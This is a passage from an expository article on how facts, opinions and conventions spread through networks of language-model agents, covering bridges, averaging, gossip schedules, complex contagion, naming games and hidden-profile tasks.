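The number the agents agree on can still be wrong. In the DeGroot model, the group settles on a weighted average of the starting numbers, in which agents with more links count for more. With one bridge and equal weights, A5 and B1 each count for 6/52 and every other agent for 5/52. If only A1 has read that 40 pallets are coming, and the other nine agents assume 20, all ten end up at about 21.9. If A5 had read it instead, they would end up at about 22.3. More bridges would bring them to a wrong number sooner. The agents therefore need to copy a split fact like this one instead of averaging it. Averaging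 makes more sense when each agent has its own rough estimate and none has the answer, provided the errors tend to cancel out.

### One conversation at a time

So far, every link has carried a message in every round. In sequential conversation, only one pair of agents talks at a time. If software picks one of the 21 links at random for each talk, it picks the bridge once in 21 talks on average, and there is a 5 percent chance that it still won't have picked the bridge after 62 talks.

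A fact that starts with A1 takes about 11 talks on average to reach A5. It takes another 21 before A5 talks to B1, and 17 or 18 more for the fact to reach all of group B. That makes almost 50 talks, though nine would be enough in the right order, since each talk can inform one new agent. In *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, Habiba and Khan (2025) propose such random exchanges for AI agents because they need no central coordinator and survive the loss of individual agents. They also warn that information can be out of date by the time it arrives. A delivery date, for example, could change during the almost 50 talks it takes to spread.

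A single bridge still slows spread when all the agents talk in parallel. *Fast Gossip-Based Rumor Spreading Using Small Messages* (Dufoulon, Moses and Pandurangan, 2026) discusses networks in which every agent calls one random neighbour per round. In two fully linked groups joined by one link, the time to inform everyone grows in proportion to the number of agents, even though any two agents are at most three links apart. With two groups of 50, A5 and B1, the agents at either end of the bridge, each pick the other once in 50 rounds on average, so the bridge stays unused for about 25 rounds on average.

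If agents may choose whom to call, the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. But they first have to find the few links that leave their group. Earlier methods did this with messages that grew in proportion to the size of the network, which would fill a language model's context. Dufoulon and colleagues keep the messages short by having the agents in a group combine compact summaries of their links, from which they can work out a link that leads outside. A developer who already knows where the bridge is can skip this search and schedule calls across it.

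### Sixteen talks for ten facts

Suppose each of *n* agents starts with one fact, and whenever two agents talk, they tell each other everything they know. For four or more agents, the fewest talks after which everyone can know everything is 2*n* − 4, or 16 talks for ten agents. Baker and Shostak, in *Gossips and Telephones* (1972), were among several people who solved this problem at about the same time. West (1979), in *A Class of Solutions to the Gossip Problem*, counts four solutions within a year.

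This answer assumes that anyone can call anyone. On a restricted network, according to Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016), in *Simple epistemic planning*, 2*n* − 4 talks are still enough if all agents are connected and the links include a ring of four agents. Without such a ring, the minimum is 2*n* − 3. The ten-agent network has several such rings, for example A5, A1, A2 and A3, and the following schedule works:

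1. B2, B3, B4 and B5 each talk to B1. Then B1 talks to A5, and A4 talks to A5. After these six talks, A5 has seven facts.
2. A5 talks to A1, and A2 to A3. Then A5 talks to A3, and A1 to A2. After these four talks, all four agents in the ring know everything.
3. A5 talks to A4 and to B1, and B1 talks to B2, B3, B4 and B5. These six talks inform everyone else.

*Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* (2019) gives the general form of this schedule, which uses the bridge twice. A schedule that uses the bridge only once needs 17 talks, because each group must first use four talks to collect its facts at the bridge, then another four to pass on what came across.

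A network of ten agents needs at least 16 talks, even if all 45 pairs have a link. So once there is one bridge, further bridges do not reduce the number of talks in a planned schedule, though they can still save time if several pairs talk at once. An orchestrator with nine sub-agents has no ring and needs 17 talks.

Messages between agents are often one-way. If every agent can reach every other, Cooper and colleagues put the minimum number of one-way messages at 2*n* − 2 for *n* agents, or 18 for ten. Replacing each of the 16 two-way talks with a message in each direction would take 32. Agents must communicate more if they also need to know that everyone else is fully informed, as they might before signing a joint contract. By Cooper and colleagues' results, that takes at least 24 two-way talks among ten agents, and 25 are enough in the network with one bridge.

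How far a fact spreads depends on the order of the talks, because it can only travel along talks that happen one after another. Williams (2025), in *Greedy Gossiping*, calls such a chain a temporal path. Take nine talks in this order: A1 with A5, A5 with B1, B1 with each of B2 to B5, and A1 with each of A2 to A4. All ten agents now know A1's fact. With the same nine talks in reverse, A1's fact never leaves group A, because A5 and B1 talk before A5 has heard it, but all of group B's facts reach A1.

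Williams also asks what to do when there are too few talks for everyone to learn everything. If any pair may talk, the best plan is for all the other agents to call a single hub in turn, and for the hub then to call them back. After nine talks, the ten agents together hold 64 of the 100 possible copies of facts, and after fifteen they hold 97. A single hub is therefore best when talks are limited, at least if it can keep everything in its context.

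A network may not need its bridge if each agent has to learn only some of the facts. Bursian and Kokhas (2026), in *The partial gossip problem revisited*, prove how many talks it takes until everyone knows at least *k* facts. If ten agents start with one fact each and must all know five, the minimum is ten talks when any pair may talk. But two groups of five can reach the same target with six talks inside each group, so that every agent learns only its own group's facts. This network would get a full score on a test that counts how many facts each agent has, even though no facts crossed the bridge.

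These minimums assume that someone plans the order of the talks in advance. *Open Problems in a Logic of Gossips* lists it as an open problem to prove that agents who decide for themselves whom to talk to will sometimes need more than 2*n* − 4 talks.

### Do language models average?

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested the DeGroot model on language models in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. They ran networks of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents for 80 rounds on topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Each agent began for, against or neutral. In every round, it read its neighbours' latest statements and wrote a new one. A separate model, gpt-5-nano, scored how favourable each statement was. Most of the networks were random, with one-way links.

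Self-confident agents had instructions to give their own previous opinion 80 percent of the weight, and open-minded agents had instructions to give theirs 60 percent. The agents usually came close to agreement. Over 315 runs, the standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 108 further runs without the percentages in the instructions, it was 0.165.

Across 110 runs, the network's second eigenvalue predicted how quickly disagreement halved, closely matching the formula given above, and networks with more links converged faster. But the researchers varied the eigenvalue partly by changing how much weight agents gave their own opinions, so the match does not come from the links alone. In the ten-agent network with five bridges, disagreement halves in 1.7 rounds if agents weight everyone equally, but in 8.3 rounds if each gives itself 80 percent of the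 weight. Instructing agents to be stubborn can cancel most of the speedup from extra bridges.

The DeGroot model was much worse at predicting what the agents would agree on. Its forecasts of the final opinion had a root mean square error of 0.32 on the same 0-to-1 scale. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the forecasts were right 32 percent of the time, about as often as random guesses. Agents discussing bitcoin tended to end up against it even when most had started in favour, while those discussing veganism tended to end up in favour. The researchers suggest that these leanings come from the language model's training.

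The network affected how fast the agents agreed, and the model strongly influenced what they agreed on. The topics were matters of opinion, so the experiment cannot show whether agents given a split fact would copy it or dilute it. A leaning shared by the agents would reduce disagreement even without messages, and the main experiments had no message-free control. But a shared leaning alone would not explain why better-connected networks converged faster.

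### Small worlds

Real social networks often combine tight groups with short paths between distant people. In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz reproduced this combination by starting with a ring in which everyone was linked only to nearby neighbours, then moving a few links to random places. The neighbourhoods stayed dense, but the average path became much shorter. Such networks are called small worlds, and the moved links, or shortcuts, work much like local bridges.

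*Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in debates, where agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Eight GPT-4o-mini agents answered questions from ARC-Challenge (multiple choice), ScienceQA (science questions with images) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The paper compared a fully connected network, a ring, a ring with a few moved links, and a network that drew new random links in every round.

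Shortcuts did not make the agents more accurate. The network with changing random links had the highest accuracy and the lowest cost on several of the tests, and the small world came close on both. The small world's advantage was stability on GSM8K, where agreement rose more smoothly and varied less. With the changing random links, agreement fluctuated and sometimes got worse over time.

Wang and colleagues call the experiment lightweight, and its eight agents are too few to show much about shortcuts, because no two agents in a ring of eight are more than four steps apart. Every agent also gets the whole debate question at the start, so no fact has to cross the network. The researchers suggest placing shortcuts between the least and the most certain agents but have not tested this.

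In a separate simulation, an agent on a shortcut between two communities changed its view more slowly than one inside a dense neighbourhood, and often held a view between those of the two sides. In the ten-agent calculation, A5's view is similarly closer to the middle than the views of the rest of its group.

### Holding the number of links fixed

Going from one bridge to five in the ten-agent network also adds four links, so some of the improvement might come from having more links, wherever they are. Comparisons between networks of language models often have this problem. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, asked 4 to 100 agents to agree on a value in several kinds of network, and only the fully connected one succeeded consistently. With 100 agents, it took 3 rounds and 2.6 million tokens, compared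 with 15 rounds and 10.7 million tokens in a small-world network. But a fully connected network of 100 agents has 4,950 links, so the result doesn't show whether the position of the links mattered. Full connection also wasn't best at every task. When 50 agents had to form pairs, it scored only 0.24 out of 1.

We can make a fair comparison for the ten agents on paper. We keep the bridge from A5 to B1 and add four more: A1 to B2, A2 to B3, A3 to B4 and A4 to B5. We then remove four links inside the groups: A1 to A2, A3 to A4, B2 to B4 and B3 to B5. The network still has 21 links, and each agent has the same number of links as before.

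| Network | Links | Copying, worst case | Second eigenvalue | Disagreement halves every | A bridge comes up once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bridge | 21 | 3 rounds | 0.942 | 11.5 rounds | 21 random talks |
| Two bridges | 22 | 3 rounds | 0.880 | 5.4 rounds | 11 random talks |
| Five bridges, added | 25 | 2 rounds | 0.667 | 1.7 rounds | 5 random talks |
| Five bridges, four inner links removed | 21 | 2 rounds | 0.616 | 1.4 rounds | 4.2 random talks |

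The improvement remains when the inner links are removed, so it comes from where the links are. Averaging even gets slightly faster, because each agent then gives more weight to the other group.

Golub and Jackson proved a more general version for large random networks made up of groups. How long averaging takes depends on how strongly agents prefer links within their own group. It hardly depends on the total number of links, once that passes a low threshold, because doubling every agent's links inside and outside its group doesn't change the balance of influence between the two. They contrast this with a fact that spreads along shortest paths, which travels faster when there are more links and is unaffected by the preference for one's own group. A designer who wants a fact to spread quickly can therefore add links almost anywhere in a large network of this kind, but for estimates to converge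 quickly, agents need to give more weight to other groups.

*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a fair test with language models. Fifty agents in a ring each saw the estimates of their 10 or 14 nearest neighbours and had to estimate a time of day. The researchers told them to give equal weight to their own last estimate and to those of their neighbours. For comparison, the researchers rewired the links at random without changing how many each agent had. Agents in the rewired networks agreed on a single time in each of the 25 trials. In the ring, agents on gpt-5-mini with low or medium reasoning effort did not agree in any of 20 trials, although they had 30 rounds and a copied fact could have crossed the ring in five.

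In these 20 trials, neighbours gave similar times, but the times changed gradually around the ring until they had gone through all 24 hours. Each agent had about as many neighbours with slightly earlier times as with slightly later ones, so their average matched its own estimate and it had no reason to change it. The agents also started in this pattern, so it is less surprising that they stayed in it. But when the researchers shuffled the starting times, both ring trials at medium effort still ended in the same pattern.

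This trap exists only because clock times wrap around. With an ordinary quantity, such as a number of pallets, the highest and lowest estimates would move closer together. Disagreement in the same ring, with ten neighbours per agent, would then halve about every 16 rounds, leaving around a quarter after 30. The task also had no correct time, so the rewired networks agreed without being right or wrong. In a second task, agents scored short passages from 1 to 100. Rewiring also made agreement more even across the network in that task, but the researchers had no independent measure of whether the scores were better.

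## When one telling is enough and when agents wait for confirmation

In the copying model, an agent accepts a fact from the first neighbour to mention it. An agent might instead wait until a second neighbour reports the same fact, especially if it contradicts a document in the agent's context. Waiting can stop a bridge from working at all. In the ten-agent network, B1 has only one neighbour in group A, so it would never get a second report from that group.

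### One source or several

Sociologists call it simple contagion when one source is enough to pass something on, and complex contagion when a person needs two or more. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, drew the distinction to limit Granovetter's claim that "whatever is to be diffused" reaches more people over weak ties. They accept the claim for job news or a football score, which people believe and repeat the first time they hear it. But someone deciding whether to join a risky protest or adopt an unproven technology may wait until several contacts have done so.

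The distinction concerns the number of sources, which is easy to confuse with the number of messages. Suppose B1 accepts any single message from A5 with probability *P*. After *E* messages, the probability that it has accepted is

1 − (1 − *P*)^*E*

If B1 has a 10 percent chance (*P*) of accepting the fact each time A5 sends it, 20 messages raise the chance that B1 accepts it to 88 percent. This is still simple contagion, because repeated messages from A5 alone can be enough. If B1 needs two sources, no number of messages from A5 alone is enough.

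Centola and Macy give four reasons why people wait for others. Some actions are worthwhile only if enough people join in, some would look odd if nobody else did them, and excitement builds up in crowds. Only the remaining reason, credibility, applies to facts. A surprising story is less likely to be one person's invention if several people tell it. This holds only if they did not all hear it from the same person, but the model includes only the number of neighbours telling the story, not where they got it.

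### Three links that work and five that don't

Suppose every agent in the ten-agent network needs to hear the new delivery date from two neighbours before accepting it. If only A1 has read the supplier's e-mail, no other agent accepts the date, because each of the others in group A has just one informed neighbour. If A1 and A2 have both read it, A3, A4 and A5 accept the date after one round. The date spreads no further, because B1 hears it only from A5.

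Adding four more bridges does not help if no two bridges share an agent, because each agent in group B then has only one informed neighbour in group A and needs two. Three bridges are enough if they run from A4 to B1, from A5 to B1 and from A5 to B2. B1 receives the date from A4 and A5 and accepts it. B2 then receives it from A5 and B1, and the rest of group B receives it from B1 and B2.

Centola and Macy treat all the links between two neighbourhoods as one bridge and call their number its width. A wide bridge has enough links for agents on the far side to hear from several sources. If each agent needs *a* sources, the smallest width that works is

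*a* + (*a* − 1) + … + 1 = *a*(*a* + 1) / 2

The first agent on the far side needs *a* links across. The second needs one fewer because it also hears from the first, and so on. The groups therefore need three links between them if each agent requires two sources, and six if each requires three. Centola and Macy derived the formula for a ring, but it also holds for the ten agents because every agent in group B is linked to every other.

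Among people, wide bridges usually consist of strong ties, because strong ties cluster together, according to *Complex contagions* (2022). For complex contagion, this reverses Granovetter's advice and favors strong ties over weak ones. A developer connecting agents, however, can build a wide bridge from links of any strength.

Wide bridges rarely form by chance. In a large ring where everyone has links to the four nearest people, moving one link to a random place creates a shortcut for simple contagion. For complex contagion in which people need two sources, three moved links would have to connect the same two neighbourhoods, and each leaves a gap where it used to be. Centola and Macy simulated this on grids of 40,000 and 240,000 people. Moving a few links did not speed up complex contagion, and moving too many stopped it. Moving an intermediate number helped if people needed only a few sources.

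### The case for long ties

These results assume a strict threshold, so someone with too few sources never adopts. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) allowed people below the threshold to adopt on rare occasions and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider their version more realistic because studies of real adoption show that people often adopt after seeing only one contact do so. In every study they reviewed, one more adopting contact raised the adoption rate by less than a factor of five.

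The comparison is between two networks of *n* people with four ties each on average. One is a ring in which each person is linked to the four nearest people. In the other, people keep the ties to their two immediate neighbours, and random long ties replace the rest. If people need two sources before they adopt, the ring takes *n*/2 rounds to fill. In the network with long ties, someone with only one source still adopts with probability *q* per round. The time to fill that network grows roughly in proportion to √*n* / *q*, which for large *n* is less than *n*/2 as long as *q* is well above 1/√*n*. In simulations with 1,000 people, a *q* of about 0.74 percent was enough for the network with long ties to fill faster than the ring.

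The news first spreads slowly along the ring, with early adopters closing the gaps. Once the informed stretch is long enough, two of its long ties happen to end at the same distant person, who then has two sources and starts a new stretch there. Moving only a few ties still slows spread in the version where early adoption can happen only between immediate neighbours, because it creates gaps but too few long ties to form such pairs.

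Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread on real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from Facebook at 40 American colleges. With *q* at 5 percent, randomly rewiring a tenth of the ties sped up spread on average in every set of networks. In the Chinese villages, adding 10 percent more ties at random worked better than adding 25 percent more between people who already had a contact in common.

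Both results appear in the ten-agent network. The table shows how many rounds all of group B takes to accept the date once all of group A has it.

| Links between the groups | One source is enough | Two sources needed, strictly | Two needed, but a 5% chance per round with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bridge | 2 | never | about 26 |
| Five, each between a different pair | 1 | never | about 5 |
| Three, forming a wide bridge | 2 | 3 | about 3 |

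With one bridge and a 5 percent chance per round, B1 takes 20 rounds on average to accept the date. One of its neighbours accepts it about five rounds later, and the others follow in the next round.

The last column assumes that B1 reconsiders in every round. A language model can answer the same question differently the second time, but many systems run an agent only when a new message arrives. If each agent in group B reconsiders only when another neighbour accepts the date, a single bridge informs the whole group less than 1 percent of the time, and five separate bridges do so about 23 percent of the time. The wide bridge still always informs the whole group. The reply from Eckles and colleagues therefore depends on agents reconsidering many times.

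Whether one telling is enough also depends on what is spreading. Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, offered 399 people a series of gambles on draws from an urn and asked whether they would accept each one if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had. When people could see that the odds were good, 82.7 percent needed at most one peer to have accepted. When half of the balls were hidden, only 35.8 percent did. The same people can therefore pass on one thing by simple contagion and another by complex contagion. In simulations with these measured thresholds, long ties never reduced spread, but they helped only if enough people had low thresholds to keep it going.

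### How language models respond to a count

Researchers can measure an agent's threshold directly by telling a model how many of its neighbours believe a claim and recording how often it accepts the claim too. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, did this with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. A typical prompt gave a temperature forecast for Boston and said that 3 of the agent's 10 peers had accepted it, while the other 7 had not expressed a view. The model had to accept or decline the claim, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer.

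The probability of adopting a claim followed an S-shaped curve as the number of peers grew. The first few peers had little effect and the next few had a large one, which is typical of complex contagion. With Mistral, the probability reached 50 percent at 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one (fractional counts are interpolated). The number of peers needed also depended on how the prompt described them. With Qwen, a plausible claim reached 50 percent at 3 peers if the prompt called them experts and at 9.4 if it called them unreliable.

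However, the threshold may come partly from the instructions. The standard prompt included the instruction "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", with an exception for clearly false claims. Qwen accepted even implausible claims from a single peer when prompted to be credulous, and accepted nothing when prompted to be very sceptical. So a developer can switch an agent between simple and complex contagion by rewriting a few sentences of its prompt, which is not possible with people.

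Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 agents and chose claims that sometimes spread and sometimes died out. With Qwen, they reached an average of 67 percent of the agents in a clustered ring, but only 43 percent in a mostly random network with the same number of links. With Mistral, the figures were 83 and 65 percent. Centola and Macy would predict this difference. Early adoption could not offset the random networks' disadvantage because agents almost never adopted a claim without reinforcement.

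Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, also varied how many neighbours an agent has. Their agents ran on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and played social media users who try to maximise engagement. Each agent saw one of four political posts and how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, then decided whether to share it. The researchers repeated every combination 200 times.

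Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the proportion of the accounts it followed that had already shared it. When 2 out of 10 had, agents shared the post at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 out of 100 had, which is the same proportion, they shared it between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. The number needed also rose with the number of accounts followed. Agents that followed 20 accounts became more likely than not to share a post once about 6 or 7 of those accounts had, while agents that followed 152 needed roughly 12 to 18.

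One supporter was sometimes enough to get an agent to share a post. Agents with one supporter among three contacts shared a post about the right to own a gun 82 percent of the time, but they shared the other posts at most 23 percent of the time. In a sparse network of 1,000 agents, where most had few contacts, the gun post was also the only one that spread suddenly, from 1.6 percent of the agents to about 73 percent.

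The size of a bridging agent's own group therefore matters. B1 has one informed neighbour out of five. In a group of 50, it would have one out of 50, and the agents in this experiment hardly ever shared a post with so little support. But what an agent shares doesn't necessarily reflect what it believes, because an agent instructed to maximise engagement has a reason to follow the crowd either way.

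Both experiments also gave the agents only a count, with no argument or evidence for the claim. If A5 forwards the supplier's e-mail, B1 has a reason to change the date that doesn't depend on how many others have changed it. In the coordination tests of Grötschla and colleagues, agents wrote each other messages and generally accepted what a neighbour told them, which is closer to simple contagion. The S-shaped curves are therefore probably a better description of agents that know only what their neighbours think than of agents that also know their neighbours' reasons.

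### Repeated phrases on Moltbook

Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Yee and Koh traced 10,323 cascades there, most of them phrases of two to five words that one agent posted and others later used. They estimated the probability that an agent adopts a phrase after *x* exposures from the equation

log-odds = −4.88 + 0.328*x* − 0.0074*x*²

Because the last term is negative, Yee and Koh conclude that the spread is saturating, with each further exposure adding less than the one before. This would count against complex contagion, in which the second or third source makes the biggest difference.

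The equation is less clear than that, because it describes log-odds, not probabilities. If *x* is a plain count, the equation gives a probability of 1.0 percent after one exposure, 3.2 percent after five, 8.8 percent after ten and 21.8 percent after twenty. Each exposure therefore adds more than the last until somewhere past the tenth, after which the gains shrink. A second analysis in the same paper instead associates each extra exposure with a 47 percent lower rate of adoption, possibly because agents that are unlikely to use a phrase keep seeing it without adopting it, and so collect the most exposures.

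Neither analysis separates ten posts by one agent from one post by each of ten agents, so the data can't be used to distinguish simple from complex contagion in Centola and Macy's sense. Two agents can also use the same two-word phrase by coincidence. Yee and Koh's suggestion to send important updates through several independent channels may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from a count of exposures.

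### Conventions and the naming game

Much of the research on agreement among agents concerns conventions rather than facts. If group A calls a folder "inbound" and group B calls it "arrivals", neither is wrong, but they will have trouble finding each other's files. Researchers study such choices with the naming game, in which two agents score if they independently pick the same name but get no reward for agreement across the whole population.

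In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash, each linked to three others, play the game with ten letters as names. In every round, software picked one link at random, and the two agents gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. The researchers tested eight networks with agents that had a memory of their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings, and ran each combination 18 times, for a total of 432 runs. Without any history, the model chose all ten letters about equally often, so a shared preference for one letter is unlikely to explain the agreement.

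In all eight networks, bridging agents did worse at this game than other agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert identified them by betweenness, or how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between others. An agent with a betweenness 0.1 above its network's average matched its partners about 5 percentage points less often if it remembered two meetings, and about 7 points less often if it remembered five or ten. Agents whose neighbours were linked to each other did better than average.

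The ten-agent network shows why. Suppose group A has settled on the letter C and group B on D. A1 always matches its partners. A5 matches 80 percent of the time if it uses C, because four of its five neighbours are in group A, but only 20 percent if it switches to D. So A5 does best to stay with C, and B1 with D, even though both lose points whenever they meet. The agents in the experiment behaved roughly like this. The rule that best fitted their choices was to pick the letter their recent partners had used most.

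Contact between groups seems to help a population agree, even when the agents that provide it do worse themselves. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiments, the four networks with short paths and little clustering ended with fewer letters in use than the four with tighter groups or more centralised structures. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured how well each agent did for itself and did not remove any links to see what would happen to the rest, so the penalty for bridging agents does not mean that a network would be better off without them.

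Memory had opposite effects on speed in the two kinds of network:

| Network | Meetings remembered | Rounds until settled | Matches in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths, little clustering | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Short paths, little clustering | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised or clustered, longer paths | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised or clustered, longer paths | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

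"Settled" means that the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, which may be more than one, so settling in 190 rounds, as in the last row, was not a success. With long memories, agents in tight groups quickly became sure of their own group's letter, and different groups kept different letters. Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network. It also keeps conflicting experiences from the two sides in a bridging agent's context for longer.

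Other base models would probably have made similar choices. When the researchers showed 240 of the same histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the models picked the same letter as Gemini in 95.4 and 94.2 percent of cases, respectively. The researchers did not run whole games with either model.

### Sparse networks and committed agents

Passaro and colleagues ran the game with two words and far more agents. In a random network where each agent had only four links, 10,000 QwQ-32B agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to settle, across eleven word pairs, as when any agent could meet any other. With 16 links per agent, no pair took more than 1.8 times as long, so agents do not need many links to avoid most of the delay. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception, and for a few word pairs its agents settled faster in the sparse network.

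Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" reliably agreed only in sparse networks. They never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each had four links, whether there were 1,000 agents or 100,000. The agents also had to keep the same neighbours, and they never agreed when the researchers reshuffled all the links before every meeting. Lasting neighbours can presumably agree among themselves first and then persuade others. Sparse links did not help with every word pair, however, and Llama agents choosing between "more" and "less" still failed to agree in almost every run.

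The network's structure sometimes determined which word won. In populations of 100,000 GPT-4o agents, "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, and "he" won every run when each agent had four links.

Passaro and colleagues also tested how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention that all the other agents follow. A committed agent always gives the alternative word, whatever its partners do. In a network of 10,000 agents with a few very well-connected ones, the median share needed was 3 percent when the committed agents had the most links, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they had the fewest links. The order was the same for every model and word pair.

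The researchers ranked positions by the number of links, so this is not a result about bridging agents. A5 has five links, just one more than A1, even though it lies on far more of the shortest paths. An agent with hundreds of links inside one group would rank at the top without bridging anything. We therefore still don't know how many committed agents it would take at the bridges.

### Why a delivery date is not a convention

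In the naming game, an agent's only evidence is the other agents' choices. If most of A5's partners use C, C is the right answer for A5. But the shipment arrives on Thursday even if nine of the ten agents say Monday. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert leave open whether their results hold when some answers are better supported than others. We also can't tell from the reversal between "she" and "he" whether sparse networks make agents more or less accurate, because neither word was correct.

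The results on conventions apply to facts only if agents answer factual questions by trying to fit in with their neighbours. B1 would then count four neighbours for Monday and one for Thursday, and stay with Monday. The response curves suggest that some models do something like this when they know only how many neighbours gave each answer.

The date is also a correction, and corrections may be harder to spread than claims on which agents have no view yet. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested how firmly agents hold a belief. They added permanent believers to a network until everyone agreed, then gradually reduced the number of permanent believers to zero. The other agents kept the belief, even when it was implausible and had taken a lot of pressure to establish. The experiment did not include a competing claim, such as a new date, so it shows only that agents keep a belief after the permanent believers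 are gone.

A developer can have agents send evidence along with a factual claim, which isn't possible with a convention. If A5 forwards the supplier's e-mail and B1 reads it, one link may be enough where a bare claim would have needed three. The e-mail also gives B1 more information than a second agent's word would. In the wide bridge, A4 and A5 both tell B1 that the shipment comes on Thursday, but both got the date from A1 and A2, who had read the same e-mail. B1 therefore has only one piece of evidence, and if the supplier typed the wrong day, A4 and A5 will both confirm the mistake.

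## What a bridging agent passes on

In the ten-agent network, a new delivery date can reach group B only if A5 reads the message, decides the date is worth mentioning, remembers it until the next talk with B1 and repeats it correctly. B1 then has to believe it. If each of these five steps works 95 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, the date reaches group B only 77 percent of the time. In experiments, the steps fail at very different rates. Strong models rarely garble a fact they are told to repeat, but agents in a free discussion often never mention the one fact that the others lack.

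### Reading: links that carry no influence

An agent with many neighbours may take in only part of what they send. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, therefore distinguish an agent's exposure, meaning the messages it could read, from the influence those messages actually have on it. They give each neighbour a score, which is its share of the agent's exposure multiplied by a measure of how central the neighbour is in the network. The influence of agent *j* on agent *i* is then

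*C*ᵢⱼ = *s*ᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ *s*ᵢₖ^(1/β)

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the score and β is the attention width. At a width of 1, influence is proportional to the scores. A very large width spreads it equally over all neighbours, and a width near zero gives almost all of it to the neighbour with the highest score.

Suppose B1 hears equally often from its five neighbours, but B2 is twice as central as each of the others. A5 then has 17 percent of the influence on B1 at a width of 1, 7 percent at 0.3 and 0.1 percent at 0.1. The bridge is there in all three cases, but at a width of 0.1 it has almost no effect on B1.

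Liu and colleagues show that the width separates two regimes when agents average estimates with independent errors. They measure accuracy by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted estimates that would give an equally accurate average. In the narrow regime, agents herd. If nearly all of them give their highest score to the same agent, the effective sample size is at most 8, however many agents there are. In the wide regime, with links that run both ways, it approaches

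(Σ*d*ᵢ)² / Σ*d*ᵢ²

where *d*ᵢ is the number of links agent *i* has. The ten-agent network reaches 9.9 out of 10. An orchestrator with nine sub-agents reaches only 3.6, because the lead agent's own first estimate counts for half of the result. Wide attention therefore produces the wisdom of crowds only if agents have similar numbers of links.

The experiments used copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one task, 24 agents each held a different clue and had to pool them. In another, 16 agents played Werewolf, a game in which players vote on which of them is secretly the werewolf. With a source of wrong answers in the most influential position, widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points in the clue task and 61 in Werewolf. Without the dominant wrong source, narrow attention no longer caused a collapse.

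The attention width in these experiments was a software setting. The software showed each agent messages from only enough neighbours to make up 90 percent of the influence on it, so at a width of 0.1, B1 would see B2's messages and nothing from A5. The results show what happens when agents don't get some messages, but not how narrow a language model's own attention is.

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy that lowers a source's weight as its share of everyone's attention grows. In the clue task with narrow attention, accuracy rose from 10 to 61 percent over the discussion. A developer who knows where the bridge is can take the simpler option of reserving space in B1's context for A5's messages.

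### Selecting: facts that agents know but don't mention

An agent that has read a fact may not pass it on. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Dynamic Diffusion Process of LLM-based Agents under Information Asymmetry*, gave news items of about 50 words to groups of five GPT-4o mini agents playing characters with names and jobs. The agents had ten rounds to send messages, including to new characters they invented. The researchers compared the share of agents that knew an item with the share that had passed it on. The difference was largest for gossip about other people, and agents were more willing to share news that concerned them.

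The measurement is rough because a message counted as passing on the item only if software rated the two texts as more than 80 percent similar, so a loose paraphrase could be counted as not passing it on. But if agents prefer to pass on what concerns them, that would be a particular problem in a bridging agent. The new date may not affect A5's work with suppliers but may matter a great deal to group B's work with customers.

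Social psychologists have a sharper test of selection, the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. A group has to choose between several options. The facts that every member has favour a wrong option, while the facts divided among the members together favour the right one. No member knows which of their own facts the others also have.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example with four agents and three places of refuge. All four agents know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it. In addition, each agent has one fact of its own:

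- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

You can't conclude much from any one of these facts. But the river and the dam together mean the bridge will flood, and the truck and the fire together suggest nobody can get through the tunnel. The remaining option is North Hill, which still has a driveway.

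Li and colleagues built HiddenBench from 65 such tasks. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if agents given all the facts were right at least 80 percent of the time, and agents each given only some of the facts were right at most 20 percent of the time before discussion. Low accuracy before discussion is therefore built into the benchmark, and the result of interest is how much discussion improves it.

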